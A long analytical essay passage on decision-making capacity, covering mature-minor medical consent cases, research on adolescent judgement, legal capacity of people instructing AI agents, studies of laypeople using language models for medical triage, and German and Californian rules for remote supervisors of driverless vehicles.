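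The American case *Cardwell v. Bechtol* was decided two years later, in 1987. Sandra Cardwell was 17 years and 7 months old when she saw an osteopath about her bad back. He had treated her father, but she didn't tell her parents about the visit, and she paid with one of her father's signed cheques. The osteopath manipulated her spine, and by the time she got home she couldn't walk unaided. She had a herniated disc and needed surgery, and at the trial she still lacked normal bowel control. Her family argued that the osteopath had committed battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without valid consent. The Supreme Court of Tennessee restored the jury's verdict in his favour.

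The judges in Cardwell's case relied on an old guideline, the rule of sevens. A child under seven has no capacity. From seven to 14 the law presumes that a child lacks capacity, and from 14 it presumes that a minor has it, but evidence can overturn either presumption. The jury considers the minor's experience, education and judgement, along with the risks of the treatment. Cardwell had good grades, had driven since she was 16 and had used her father's cheques responsibly since she was 14. Her driving licence therefore counted as evidence that she was mature enough to make a medical decision.

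The judges also treated capacity, information and skill as separate questions. A patient with capacity might lack the information needed for valid consent, and a patient who gave valid consent might still receive incompetent treatment. Only the competence of the treatment depends on the skill of the person performing it. The judges defended the exception with a maxim from an earlier case: "Where the reason fails the rule should not apply."

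### Refusing treatment that could save a life

In 1989 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled on the case of E.G., a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood transfusions for leukaemia at 17. Her doctor expected her to die within a month without them. He testified that transfusions and chemotherapy bring about remission in roughly 80% of such patients, but that only 20 to 25% survive in the long term. The court held that a mature minor may refuse treatment, but only if a judge finds clear and convincing evidence of maturity and weighs it against other interests, including the preservation of life. A parent's objection to the refusal would count heavily. The court never decided whether E.G. had been mature enough, because by then she had received transfusions and turned 18.

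The dissent in *People v. E.G.* argued that the legislature had set a clear age limit and that an exception for mature minors takes away the protection the limit gives them. This objection is serious when the decision could be fatal. If the court had found E.G. immature, it could have made her accept treatment that gave her a chance of living.

In *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a girl aged 14 years and 10 months who was bleeding internally from Crohn's disease and refused a blood transfusion for the same religious reason. Manitoba law presumed that patients aged 16 or over could decide for themselves, but let judges order treatment in a younger child's best interests. The majority upheld the law by interpreting "best interests" to mean that a child's views count for more as the child matures. Judges must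 examine that maturity more closely when the decision could do more harm. Children under 16 must therefore have a chance to prove that they are mature enough to decide.

Judges have disagreed about whether courts can say in advance which ages are too young. The Court of Appeal's *Bell v Tavistock* (2021) concerned puberty blockers, drugs that suppress the physical changes of puberty, for children with gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between their sex and their gender identity). The year before, High Court judges had listed eight things that a child under 16 must understand before consenting, some of which experts disputed. The judges thought a child of 13 or under was highly unlikely to be competent, and were very doubtful about 14- and 15-year-olds.

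The Court of Appeal overturned this. Its judges said that the High Court had not been in a position to generalise about ages, that doctors should assess each patient, and that the cost and delay of going to court would in practice deny many children treatment. In December 2024 the UK government, citing safety, indefinitely banned new prescriptions of the drugs to under-18s for this condition, except in research. The doctrine lets a competent minor accept a treatment that doctors may offer, but does not oblige anyone to offer it.

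### Laws that protect parents' authority

In 2023, Tennessee's legislators restricted the exception that *Cardwell* created by passing the Mature Minor Doctrine Clarification Act (LegiScan, *TN HB1380*, 2023). The Act forbids healthcare providers from vaccinating most people under 18 without a parent's informed consent, and providers who break this rule can lose their licence. The legislators interpreted *Cardwell* as a rule for juries in injury cases that had left the general requirement of parental consent intact. They also quoted a 1979 US Supreme Court opinion that most adolescents can't make sound judgements about their need for medical care.

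The following year, the Tennessee General Assembly passed the *Families' Rights and Responsibilities Act*. The state's health department interpreted it to mean that public clinics must stop giving teenagers birth control, pregnancy tests and treatment for sexually transmitted infections without parental consent, according to Wadhwani's *Dept. of Health denying teens preventative healthcare, citing new parental consent law*. This interpretation may have been too broad. The state's consent statute, as quoted in an attorney general's opinion reprinted in Ezel's *TN Opinion No. 25-05* (2025), made exceptions for "statutory law, case law, or court order", and *Cardwell* is case law. But legislators amended the consent rules again a few months later, according to Plural Policy's *HB 826* (2025), so this argument may no longer work.

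The vaccination law is hard to explain as a judgement about capacity, because a routine vaccine carries little risk and would need less scrutiny than most treatments on Canada's sliding scale. Tennessee's other age rules didn't follow capacity closely either. *Minor Consent and Confidentiality* (English and Gudeman, 2024) reports that in May 2024, doctors there could treat a minor of any age for a sexually transmitted infection without telling the parents, but minors with a serious mental illness had to be 16 to make their own decisions about outpatient care. The first rule makes sense as a way to get infected people treated, whether or not they understand the treatment well.

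The legislators also cited parents' constitutional right to make decisions about their children. An Ohio judge quoted in *Cardwell* argued that parents may have to pay for a child's care if an operation goes badly. Neither argument depends on how well the child reasons. A parental-consent rule based on them could stand even if most 16-year-olds were shown to decide as well as adults, but its supporters would then have to justify it by parents' interests.

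### Understanding, appreciating, reasoning and choosing

Clinicians often assess capacity with four criteria that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988). The patient must understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to their own situation, reason about the options and express a choice.

Suppose a 15-year-old footballer has torn a ligament in her knee. She can have surgery now, or try months of physiotherapy and have surgery later if the knee keeps giving way. Surgery carries a small risk of infection and, because she is still growing, of disturbing bone growth.

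To show understanding, she should explain both options and their main risks in her own words. Appreciation is harder, since she might recite the usual recovery time correctly and still believe she'll be playing in six weeks because she is fitter than other patients. Reasoning means comparing the options in light of what matters to her, perhaps weighing playing next season against the condition of her knee at 40. Finally, she has to state a choice and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it. If she changes her mind every time her coach rings, she may not be ready to decide.

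The minor doesn't have to agree with the surgeon. Adults are allowed to make unwise decisions about their own bodies, and a test that passed minors only when they agreed with the doctor would measure obedience. She also doesn't need to know how to repair a ligament.

### How well adolescents decide

In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982), Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell interviewed 96 people, 24 each at ages 9, 14, 18 and 21, about invented medical dilemmas. Overall, the 14-year-olds did not differ from the adults. The nine-year-olds understood and reasoned less well, yet their choices were about as reasonable as everyone else's, so a sensible choice is weak evidence of capacity. With only 24 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two group averages is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so the study could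 have missed a moderate difference.

In *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, Hein and colleagues (2014) gave 161 Dutch patients aged 6 to 18, all eligible for medical research, an interview that scores the four abilities, and compared the results with experts' judgements. The interview would score a child the experts considered competent above one they didn't about 78% of the time. Based on the interview's results, children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent and those older than 11.2 probably were. These ages are far below most legal limits, but joining a study is usually a much less serious decision than refusing a transfusion.

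Both studies tested people who had time to think calmly. *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle and colleagues, 2019) compared thinking ability with self-restraint in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from 11 countries. Thinking ability reached adult levels at around 16, but self-restraint, which matters most when people are excited or under pressure, was still developing after 18. Steinberg and colleagues (2009) had found a similar gap among 935 Americans in *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?*

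Friends can lead adolescents to take more risks. Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game either alone or with two peers, and playing with peers increased risk-taking more among adolescents than among adults. This fits the crash figures for teenagers who drive with teenage passengers.

Critics doubt that maturity arrives at any particular age. Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009) argued in *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy* that ability varies with the task and with how much support a person gets. A meta-analysis by Defoe and colleagues (2015) found that adolescents took more risks than adults but about as many as children, which is hard to reconcile with theories that risk-taking peaks in the teens. None of these experiments tested frightened teenagers in hospital.

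Sixteen looks like a reasonable age for medical decisions that patients can make privately and without hurry. For other decisions, changing the circumstances may help more than raising the age. The footballer can take a week to think and talk to a doctor without her coach in the room, though the Canadian girl couldn't wait that long because she was bleeding.

### A fixed age or individual assessment

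A fixed age is easy to apply but wrong for some people. In Hein and colleagues' study, the best single cut-off, 10.4 years, misclassified between 16% and 19% of the children, judged against the interview. Individual assessments are sometimes wrong too, and someone has to carry them out.

Let $p$ be the share of minors of a given age who have the capacity for a particular decision. Let $H$ be the harm from a wrong answer, $e$ the assessor's error rate and $k$ the cost of each assessment, including delay. A fixed rule can at best give everyone of that age the answer that is right for the majority, so it is wrong for the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Assessing each minor is therefore better when

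$$\min(p,\,1-p) > e+\frac{k}{H}$$

Suppose assessors are wrong 20% of the time, a mistake does 100 units of harm and a doctor's assessment costs 5. The right-hand side is 0.25, so individual assessment is worthwhile only at ages where between a quarter and three-quarters of minors have capacity. A fixed rule does better for much younger or much older children. The rule of sevens works in much the same way, since it gives a firm answer for very young children and allows evidence more weight at later ages.

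If every case had to go to court at a cost of 40, the right-hand side would be 0.6. The left-hand side can't exceed 0.5, so court assessment would never be worthwhile, which was roughly the Court of Appeal's objection in *Bell*. But if a mistake does 1,000 units of harm, the right-hand side drops to 0.24, even with the court's costs. It makes sense to let a doctor decide about contraception and a judge about a fatal refusal of treatment. The model treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, which is wrong for E.G., since a mistaken refusal would have killed her.

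Assessors may also be biased. A doctor could easily mistake fluency for understanding, which would favour teenagers from educated families, or see disagreement as immaturity. Canadian judges have to consider whether a minor's views reflect their core values and how family relationships affect their independent judgement. A religious upbringing could count for a girl on the first point and against her on the second. A fixed age limit avoids this kind of prejudice, though the age chosen can still be unfair to a whole group.

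Predictability is the best argument for a fixed age. Cardwell's osteopath assumed from her manner that she was an adult, and almost five years passed between the treatment and the ruling that her consent was valid. In *Gillick*, a lower-court judge had called case-by-case assessment "singularly unattractive and impracticable". Scarman replied that fixed limits are artificial when growing up is "a continuous process", and that Parliament should set them if it wanted certainty. Parliament had already passed a law in 1969 that made consent at 16 as effective as an adult's. Fixing the age at 16 for most treatment and assessing younger patients individually seems the best compromise, because it gives doctors a clear answer for many patients and still lets a capable 15-year-old consent.

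### When an AI gives the diagnosis or the treatment

If an AI can read the footballer's scan, recommend surgery and control the instruments well enough, the surgeon's skill is no longer necessary, but the footballer still has to understand and weigh the same things as before. *Cardwell* already treats skill and consent as separate questions. Operating without valid consent would be battery even if the operation went perfectly, and her consent would not excuse carelessness.

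Better treatment could still affect her right to decide, though indirectly. If the AI made surgery much safer, a court using Canada's sliding scale would have less reason to examine her maturity closely. However good the surgery, she would still have to live with the result and decide how much a season of football is worth to her.

Replacing the doctor also removes the person who normally assesses capacity. The House of Lords trusted doctors to do this partly because their profession could discipline those who abused the role. No medical board can discipline software, so either the provider would have to answer for its assessments or a human clinician would have to make them. An AI could ask the four sets of questions, but someone should first compare its conclusions with those of experts, as Hein and colleagues did with their interview. It would also need to verify who the user is. If an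 online service relies on what users type, a 13-year-old can claim to be 18, which is also a weakness of the questionnaire for buying statins.

AI could help more minors understand a choice well enough to pass the test. It can explain a risk repeatedly, in the patient's first language and at any hour, then ask her to explain it back. Since capacity depends partly on how well someone has explained the choice, some patients who fail after a ten-minute appointment might pass after an hour of good explanation. But if the AI coaches her on the assessor's questions, she may learn the answers without appreciating that they apply to her, so the assessor should ask questions she hasn't practised.

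Persuasion is the greater danger. *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil et al., 1982) found that people choosing between treatments for lung cancer favoured surgery more when shown the odds of surviving than when shown the odds of dying. This framing also affected doctors, so passing a capacity test does not protect a minor from it. An AI system that talks to a teenager every day would have many more chances to influence her, and its provider might earn money from the operation.

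The provider should at least present risks in both forms and let someone with no stake in the treatment confirm the choice. A transcript would help a reviewer spot pressure that a private conversation with a doctor would have hidden. But parents might ask to see the transcript, and a girl who expects them to read it may decide not to ask for help.

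## What a person needs to instruct an AI agent

An AI agent is software that acts for its user, for example by booking flights or signing contracts. The user, called the principal, needs the legal power to make the deal and enough practical competence to get a useful result. A principal often has to write instructions from scratch, whereas a patient deciding about surgery has a doctor's proposal to respond to. A more skilful agent doesn't add to the principal's legal power, and it helps in practice less than its exam scores suggest.

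### Whose capacity counts

Brokers and lawyers have long signed contracts for clients who know less than they do, so the law already deals with agents more skilled than their principals. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is the main summary of the American rules. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 3.04, people can act through an agent if they would have the capacity to do the same thing in person at the moment the agent acts. Under section 3.05, almost anyone can be an agent. An adult can therefore send a 15-year-old to sign a lease, and the lease binds the adult. But a 15-year-old who sends an expert property lawyer has no more capacity to make a lease than if they had signed it themselves.

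Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets people act through others without escaping the consequences of their choices. If hiring an agent also gave a person new legal powers, a minor could get around every limit on minors' contracts by subscribing to an AI agent.

An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because a machine or program can't be one, even when it works as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). A court would more naturally treat it as a tool of the person using it, and a tool adds no legal powers either.

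The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers contracts made by software. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the rule, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. An adult therefore can't cancel a purchase just because an agent made it without their knowledge. Ordinary contract law still governs other questions, including whether the buyer had the legal capacity to make a contract.

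Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, filed in November 2025, is about whether a shopping agent may enter customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission, not whether those customers had the legal capacity to buy.

### A 15-year-old's shares and lease

Suppose a 15-year-old has $2,000 in savings and tells her AI agent to buy shares with it from a broker. In most American states she can cancel the contract until she turns 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards, but the broker can't. If she paid $K$ and the shares are now worth $S$, her position is worth

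$$\max(S,K)$$

because she can keep a gain, or return the shares and reclaim her money after a loss. If the shares fall to $1,200, the broker loses $800. Brokers understandably don't want such customers, and usually insist that an adult hold the account for a child. A capable agent could make the problem worse by buying dozens of risky shares and cancelling only the losers.

Suppose the agent signs a one-year lease for her at $1,500 a month. She can cancel that too, and the landlord can't collect the remaining rent. The main exception is for necessities. If she had nowhere else to live and stayed for three months, she would owe a reasonable rent for that time, which might be less than $4,500. States differ on the details, particularly when a minor has lied about her age. It is unclear how a court would treat a false age that the software entered without her knowledge.

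Her parents don't automatically owe the rent. But under the American Law Institute's rules, her father could be liable if he knew the landlord thought the agent was acting for him and didn't correct the mistake. The software owes nothing, so the landlord may be worse off than with a human agent, who could be personally liable for signing on behalf of a client they knew was 15.

A good AI agent weakens one reason for the age limit on making contracts, because it can spot an unfair clause or an inflated price that a teenager would miss. The other reason still applies, because she might want something she will soon regret, such as a flat she shouldn't rent even at a good price. Legislators could reasonably let minors make small, capped purchases through an agent, but the agent's bargaining skill doesn't justify holding a 15-year-old to a year's rent.

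### Adults who lose capacity or need help

An adult might set up an agent to pay bills and reorder groceries, then develop dementia. Under section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's restatement, a human agent's authority ends when the principal, the person the agent acts for, loses capacity, but only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has recognised it. Meiklejohn, writing in the Indiana Law Journal, favours a stricter rule under which the agent has no authority over property when the principal can't understand and approve or disapprove of what the agent does. That would protect a person with dementia from an agent that keeps buying things, but it could leave their electricity bill unpaid.

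A written power of attorney can avoid this by keeping the authority in force after he loses capacity. It should name a human, who can owe him a duty of loyalty and still use AI for the paperwork. The provider of his shopping agent may be the first to see signs of a problem, for example if he orders cat food eleven times in a week. Providers should let users choose in advance whom the provider will alert.

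With help, many adults with intellectual disabilities or early dementia can make their own decisions. In supported decision-making, a person chooses a supporter who explains the options and helps to communicate the decision, but doesn't make it. Texas has recognised written agreements of this kind since 2015. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody should treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable help has failed.

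An AI agent could help an adult understand a lease, just as it could help a minor understand a medical choice, so its skill can indirectly affect its principal's legal position. It could also sway the person's decision in either case, and with a lease the risk is greater if the AI's provider earns a commission from the landlord. A human agent generally can't take such a commission without the principal's informed consent, and AI providers should have to meet the same standard.

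### Good models, poor results

Most adults have the legal capacity to instruct an AI, but they may not do it well. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 British adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026; preprint 2025). Participants read medical scenarios and imagined being the patient at home. They chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

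When given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of identifying a relevant condition.

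In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of conversations, so some of the loss came before the user had to judge anything. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

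The rest of the loss came afterwards. Let $m$ be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, and $k$ the share of those in which the user includes it in the final answer. Ignoring users who thought of the condition unaided, the share of correct final answers is

$$c=mk$$

With $m$ at 0.69 and $c$ below 0.345, $k$ is at most about one half. Counting the users who needed no help would lower $k$ further. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Users named 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked at random from the model's list.

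Comparing the users with the models working alone is somewhat unfair to the users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers. The participants also weren't ill, and might have described the pain better if it had been their own. Neither point explains why people with a model did no better than people with a search engine.

Most medical benchmarks start with a finished case, so they leave out the interview in which a doctor turns a patient's story into that case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for this missing step. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, but the simulated patients did better, and their results barely predicted those of the real participants.

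### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models know more medicine. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases. That study tested the models without users, so it can't show whether people now get better results with AI.

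The most encouraging evidence comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user about their symptoms. The interviewing agents' diagnoses were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led agent's, judged against diagnoses participants reported receiving from a healthcare provider. Agents that chose their own questions did about as well as those that worked from a doctor's standard list.

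This suggests that an AI can draw out useful facts that a user wouldn't volunteer. But Breda and colleagues scored the AI's diagnosis and not what the user then did, so their study provides little evidence about the second breakdown that Bean and colleagues found. A trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology comes closer to repeating Bean and colleagues' study. It compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*.

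Models don't always ask the right questions without careful design. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), 30% of failed diagnoses were due to the model not asking the decisive questions. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) found that models from several companies often left out the patient's medical history and nearly always failed to follow up unclear answers properly. Both used simulated patients, so the exact rates may differ with real ones.

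An assistant's questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or arranging a lock installation. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of the three answers each participant saw broke a stated requirement, for example by delivering a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

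People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 52% of its faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent 55 seconds reading each answer instead of 81. They also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% against 61%. The difference between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty answers was about the same in both groups (24 and 22 points), which suggests that the questions made people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Some of that willingness was reasonable, since the answers now fitted their preferences. But they accepted faulty answers most often, 60% of the time, when the mistake was in a part of the task the assistant had asked about.

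### What the principal still has to do

These failures, together with the law on capacity, point to five residual competences. None requires training in medicine or property law.

A person instructing an AI agent has to state a goal. Someone who asks for the cheapest flat near work may get one above a nightclub. A better AI can ask about noise, but it can't decide how much a quiet bedroom is worth to the tenant.

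The user also has to supply the relevant facts, the competence that a better AI can take over most fully. It can interview the user, as Breda and colleagues' agents did, or read a bank balance with permission. The user still has to answer honestly and mention facts that aren't in any record, such as a headache that came on within seconds.

Recognising when an answer is beyond the system's competence is much harder to delegate. One model in Bean and colleagues' study told a British participant to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Most British adults would notice that mistake, but few would notice an equally bad one about a drug. An AI can warn users when it is uncertain, but not about mistakes it fails to detect. Providers can help by limiting the service to tasks they have tested.

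Understanding the stakes is close to what the law means by capacity. A tenant should realise that rent will still be due if they lose their job, and a patient should know that waiting until morning could be fatal. The AI can explain these consequences, but the user still has to weigh them.

Finally, the principal has to be able to stop the agent. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a human agent loses authority once notified that the principal has withdrawn it, but a third party who reasonably believes the agent still has authority can hold the principal to a deal made afterwards. A stop button on an AI agent should therefore also alert any landlord or shop the agent is negotiating with. Stopping the agent can't undo a signed contract, so it should ask the user before signing. An AI agent can make stopping easier by pausing at the right moments, but the user has to know when to use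 a pause to stop it.

### Testing users or regulating providers

Principals could be required to pass a test of these competences, as learner drivers must pass a theory test. A test might teach people to describe all their symptoms, and would keep out some who don't understand the risks. But failing it wouldn't get anyone an appointment with a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those who use AI this way, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Without the chatbot, many would probably use a search engine, and in Bean and colleagues' study the people who did so chose the right action no more often than those who used a chatbot.

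Design duties on the provider look more promising because they help every user, including those who would fail a test. The people in Breda and colleagues' study needed no training to benefit from a better interview. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, found that people valued being asked questions even when this delayed the answer for several turns. Timing matters, though. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who types only that they feel dizzy and gets a long reply with the useful question at the end.

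After asking, the agent should check its answer against each requirement the user stated and show the result, because Zheng and colleagues found that users often don't check. It should also get confirmation before doing anything irreversible. These duties might lead providers afraid of liability to send everyone with a headache to hospital, although Bean and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

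The provider should also have to test the service with real users and measure what they decide, not just what the AI tells them. In a University of Oxford statement (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of Bean's colleagues, compares this to clinical trials for new medicines. One such trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, began in July 2026. It is designed to give 220 people either standard GPT-4o or a version that asks questions first and then sets out its advice in a fixed format. This tests a remedy for both breakdowns, though with an old model.

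Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a customer who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The customer must report the mistake promptly and return the goods unused. This already gives companies a reason to design their software carefully, but the rule doesn't cover mistakes by the customer's own agent. Legislators could extend the idea by making the agent's provider pay when the agent makes an irreversible purchase without asking.

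Testing users makes more sense for a particular power an agent has than for AI in general. Before selling complex investments to ordinary customers, European brokers generally have to ask about their knowledge and experience and warn those who seem to have too little. An agent that can borrow money to trade shares should do at least as much, and could reasonably refuse to borrow until its user can explain how they might end up owing more than their savings.

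## What the law requires of people who supervise machines

Testing everyone who uses an AI agent would do little good, but overseers are easier to regulate because checking an AI is usually a paid job. An employer can choose who does it, and a regulator can inspect that choice. Legislators have tried three approaches: requiring overseers to be able to do the task themselves, requiring them to train on the particular system they will oversee, and approving an organisation to pick and train its own staff, who then need no personal licence. Most rules mix these approaches, and some of the most detailed cover people who help driverless cars remotely.

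### Germany's technical supervisor

German law requires a technical supervisor for every driverless car on public roads. The supervisor doesn't steer. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a broken-down lorry blocks its lane, it stops and proposes a way round. The supervisor then decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving, and must contact the passengers when the car has stopped itself.

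Section 14 of the German transport ministry's 2022 ordinance on driverless vehicles (*Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*), as amended in May 2026, sets the qualifications for supervisors. A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must complete the manufacturer's training on the vehicle and hold a driving licence for its class. They must also submit a certificate of conduct and their driving record. More than three penalty points disqualifies them, whereas an ordinary German driver loses their licence at eight.

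The driving licence makes sense because the supervisor may still have to drive, even though the normal job doesn't require it. If the car stops itself because of a defect, the supervisor must take over manually until someone has fixed the defect.

The degree is harder to justify. It is probably required because the supervisor has to investigate why a car stopped itself, and whether it needed to, before letting it continue. (If the stopped car endangers traffic, someone must remove it at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the stored data.) An engineer may well be better at telling a dirty sensor from a failing one. But computer science isn't on the list of accepted degrees, so a programmer who helped write the driving software would not qualify with that degree, while someone who studied aircraft engines in 1995 would. The ordinance's degree requirement also assumes that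 engineers catch more of the car's mistakes than other people do, which should be tested by experiment.

Supervisors can use helpers, who need three years' work experience in transport or the motor trade but no degree. The manufacturer must train helpers at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Helpers need a driving licence only if they will drive the car manually or approve its manoeuvres.

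This annual test is the best part of section 14 because it comes closest to measuring what the job requires. Oddly, the section doesn't require supervisors to take it. It requires them to complete the manufacturer's training only once, so a supervisor whose helpers deal with every fault could get badly out of practice.

The ordinance also regulates the company that keeps the cars. The company must provide suitable rooms and computer systems for supervision, test-drive each car every day before service and inspect it fully every 90 days. It must report any change of supervisor immediately. If the staff no longer meet the requirements, the authority must withdraw permission to operate in that area, so the company has a strong reason to check its own staff.

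### California's remote drivers and remote assistants

California adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some took effect at once and others were to follow over the next few months, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that meets a situation it can't manage, and can make the vehicle stop, but the vehicle does the driving. The table compares the requirements for both jobs in California's testing rules with those in Germany.

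| | German supervisor | German helper | California remote driver | California remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education or experience | Engineering degree or technician's certificate | Three years in transport or the motor trade | Three years with a licence | None |
| Driving licence | For that class of vehicle | Only to drive or to approve manoeuvres | For that type of vehicle | Any valid licence |
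| Driving record | At most three penalty points | No set limit | At most one point and no at-fault injury crash in three years; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten | No set limit |
| Training | On the vehicle, by its manufacturer | The same, at least yearly, with a practical test | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |
| Check by the state | Authority sees the documents | None of the individual | Individual permit | None of the individual |

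California's DMV originally wanted remote assistants to have individual permits too. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the idea after commenters objected that assistants don't drive, so the state has no need to monitor their driving records. The department added that assistants change jobs often, which would make permits a burden on the industry. The first reason is sound, since someone who never touches the controls can't speed. The second is weak, because an assistant's advice can still put a car in the wrong place, and staff turnover is also a reason to check who is doing the job.

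The state relies on the manufacturer instead. A company must send each request only to someone it has certified for that kind of request, and must keep records of who that is. It must also explain to the department how it decides how many assistants it needs. This is mostly the second approach, training on the system, and the company does the testing.

The driving licence requirement is left over from the first approach and is now very loose. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the department accepts foreign licences, so staff can work from abroad. An assistant can therefore meet the requirement without ever being tested on American traffic rules.

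### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles to ask about their remote staff. The resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, comes from his office, not a Senate committee. It found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants worked in the Philippines, where the company required them to have a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. The report called this an "unprecedented safety risk", arguing that traffic rules differ between countries and that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American rules.

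The companies replied that their remote staff advise and don't drive, with Tesla the main exception. Its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said nobody had used it outside training.

Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, requires applicants to hold an American licence so that it can check their driving records and exclude people with serious offences (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). The licence here is evidence of character more than of skill. Zoox also requires a licence, although it stresses in its letter that its staff can't drive the cars.

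Waymo's own checks are more relevant to the job. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), all assistants take tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition. In its letter to the senator, the company added that it trains its Philippine staff in local road rules, certifies assistants separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. Assistants who make a mistake lose their certification until they are retrained. A senior team based entirely in the United States handles crashes and dealings with the police.

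The senator is right that assistants should prove they know American traffic rules, and a Philippine licence doesn't prove it. But requiring an American licence is a roundabout way to get that proof, because the licensing exam also covers parking and steering. A written test on the rules of the states where the cars run would be better, whichever country the assistant works in. Waymo may already give one, but a regulator should see the questions and the pass rates. Waymo had an outside body, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025 against an industry consortium's standard.

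Motional is a less noticed example of the same point. All of its assistants have American licences except a few who can't get one because of a physical disability. Senator Markey's office mentions this in an endnote and calls it markedly different from Waymo's policy. The motives do differ, but both companies have decided that an assistant can do the job without an American licence. Motional's decision seems right, because someone who can't work the pedals can still see that a lane is closed. Yet California's rule, as worded, would bar that person from doing this work for a company testing there, however well they knew the state's traffic law, while allowing someone with a Philippine licence to do it.

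Distance also causes delay. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its overseas ones. A car at 25 mph travels about 1.1 metres in the extra tenth of a second. This would matter a great deal to a remote driver, and the senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It matters much less when a stationary car needs advice. According to the report, nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

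None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo said the figure would help competitors and wasn't material to judging the system, since the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an assistant answers. If so, the company could publish how often a human's answer changed what the car did. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. These are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

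### A wrong answer about a school bus

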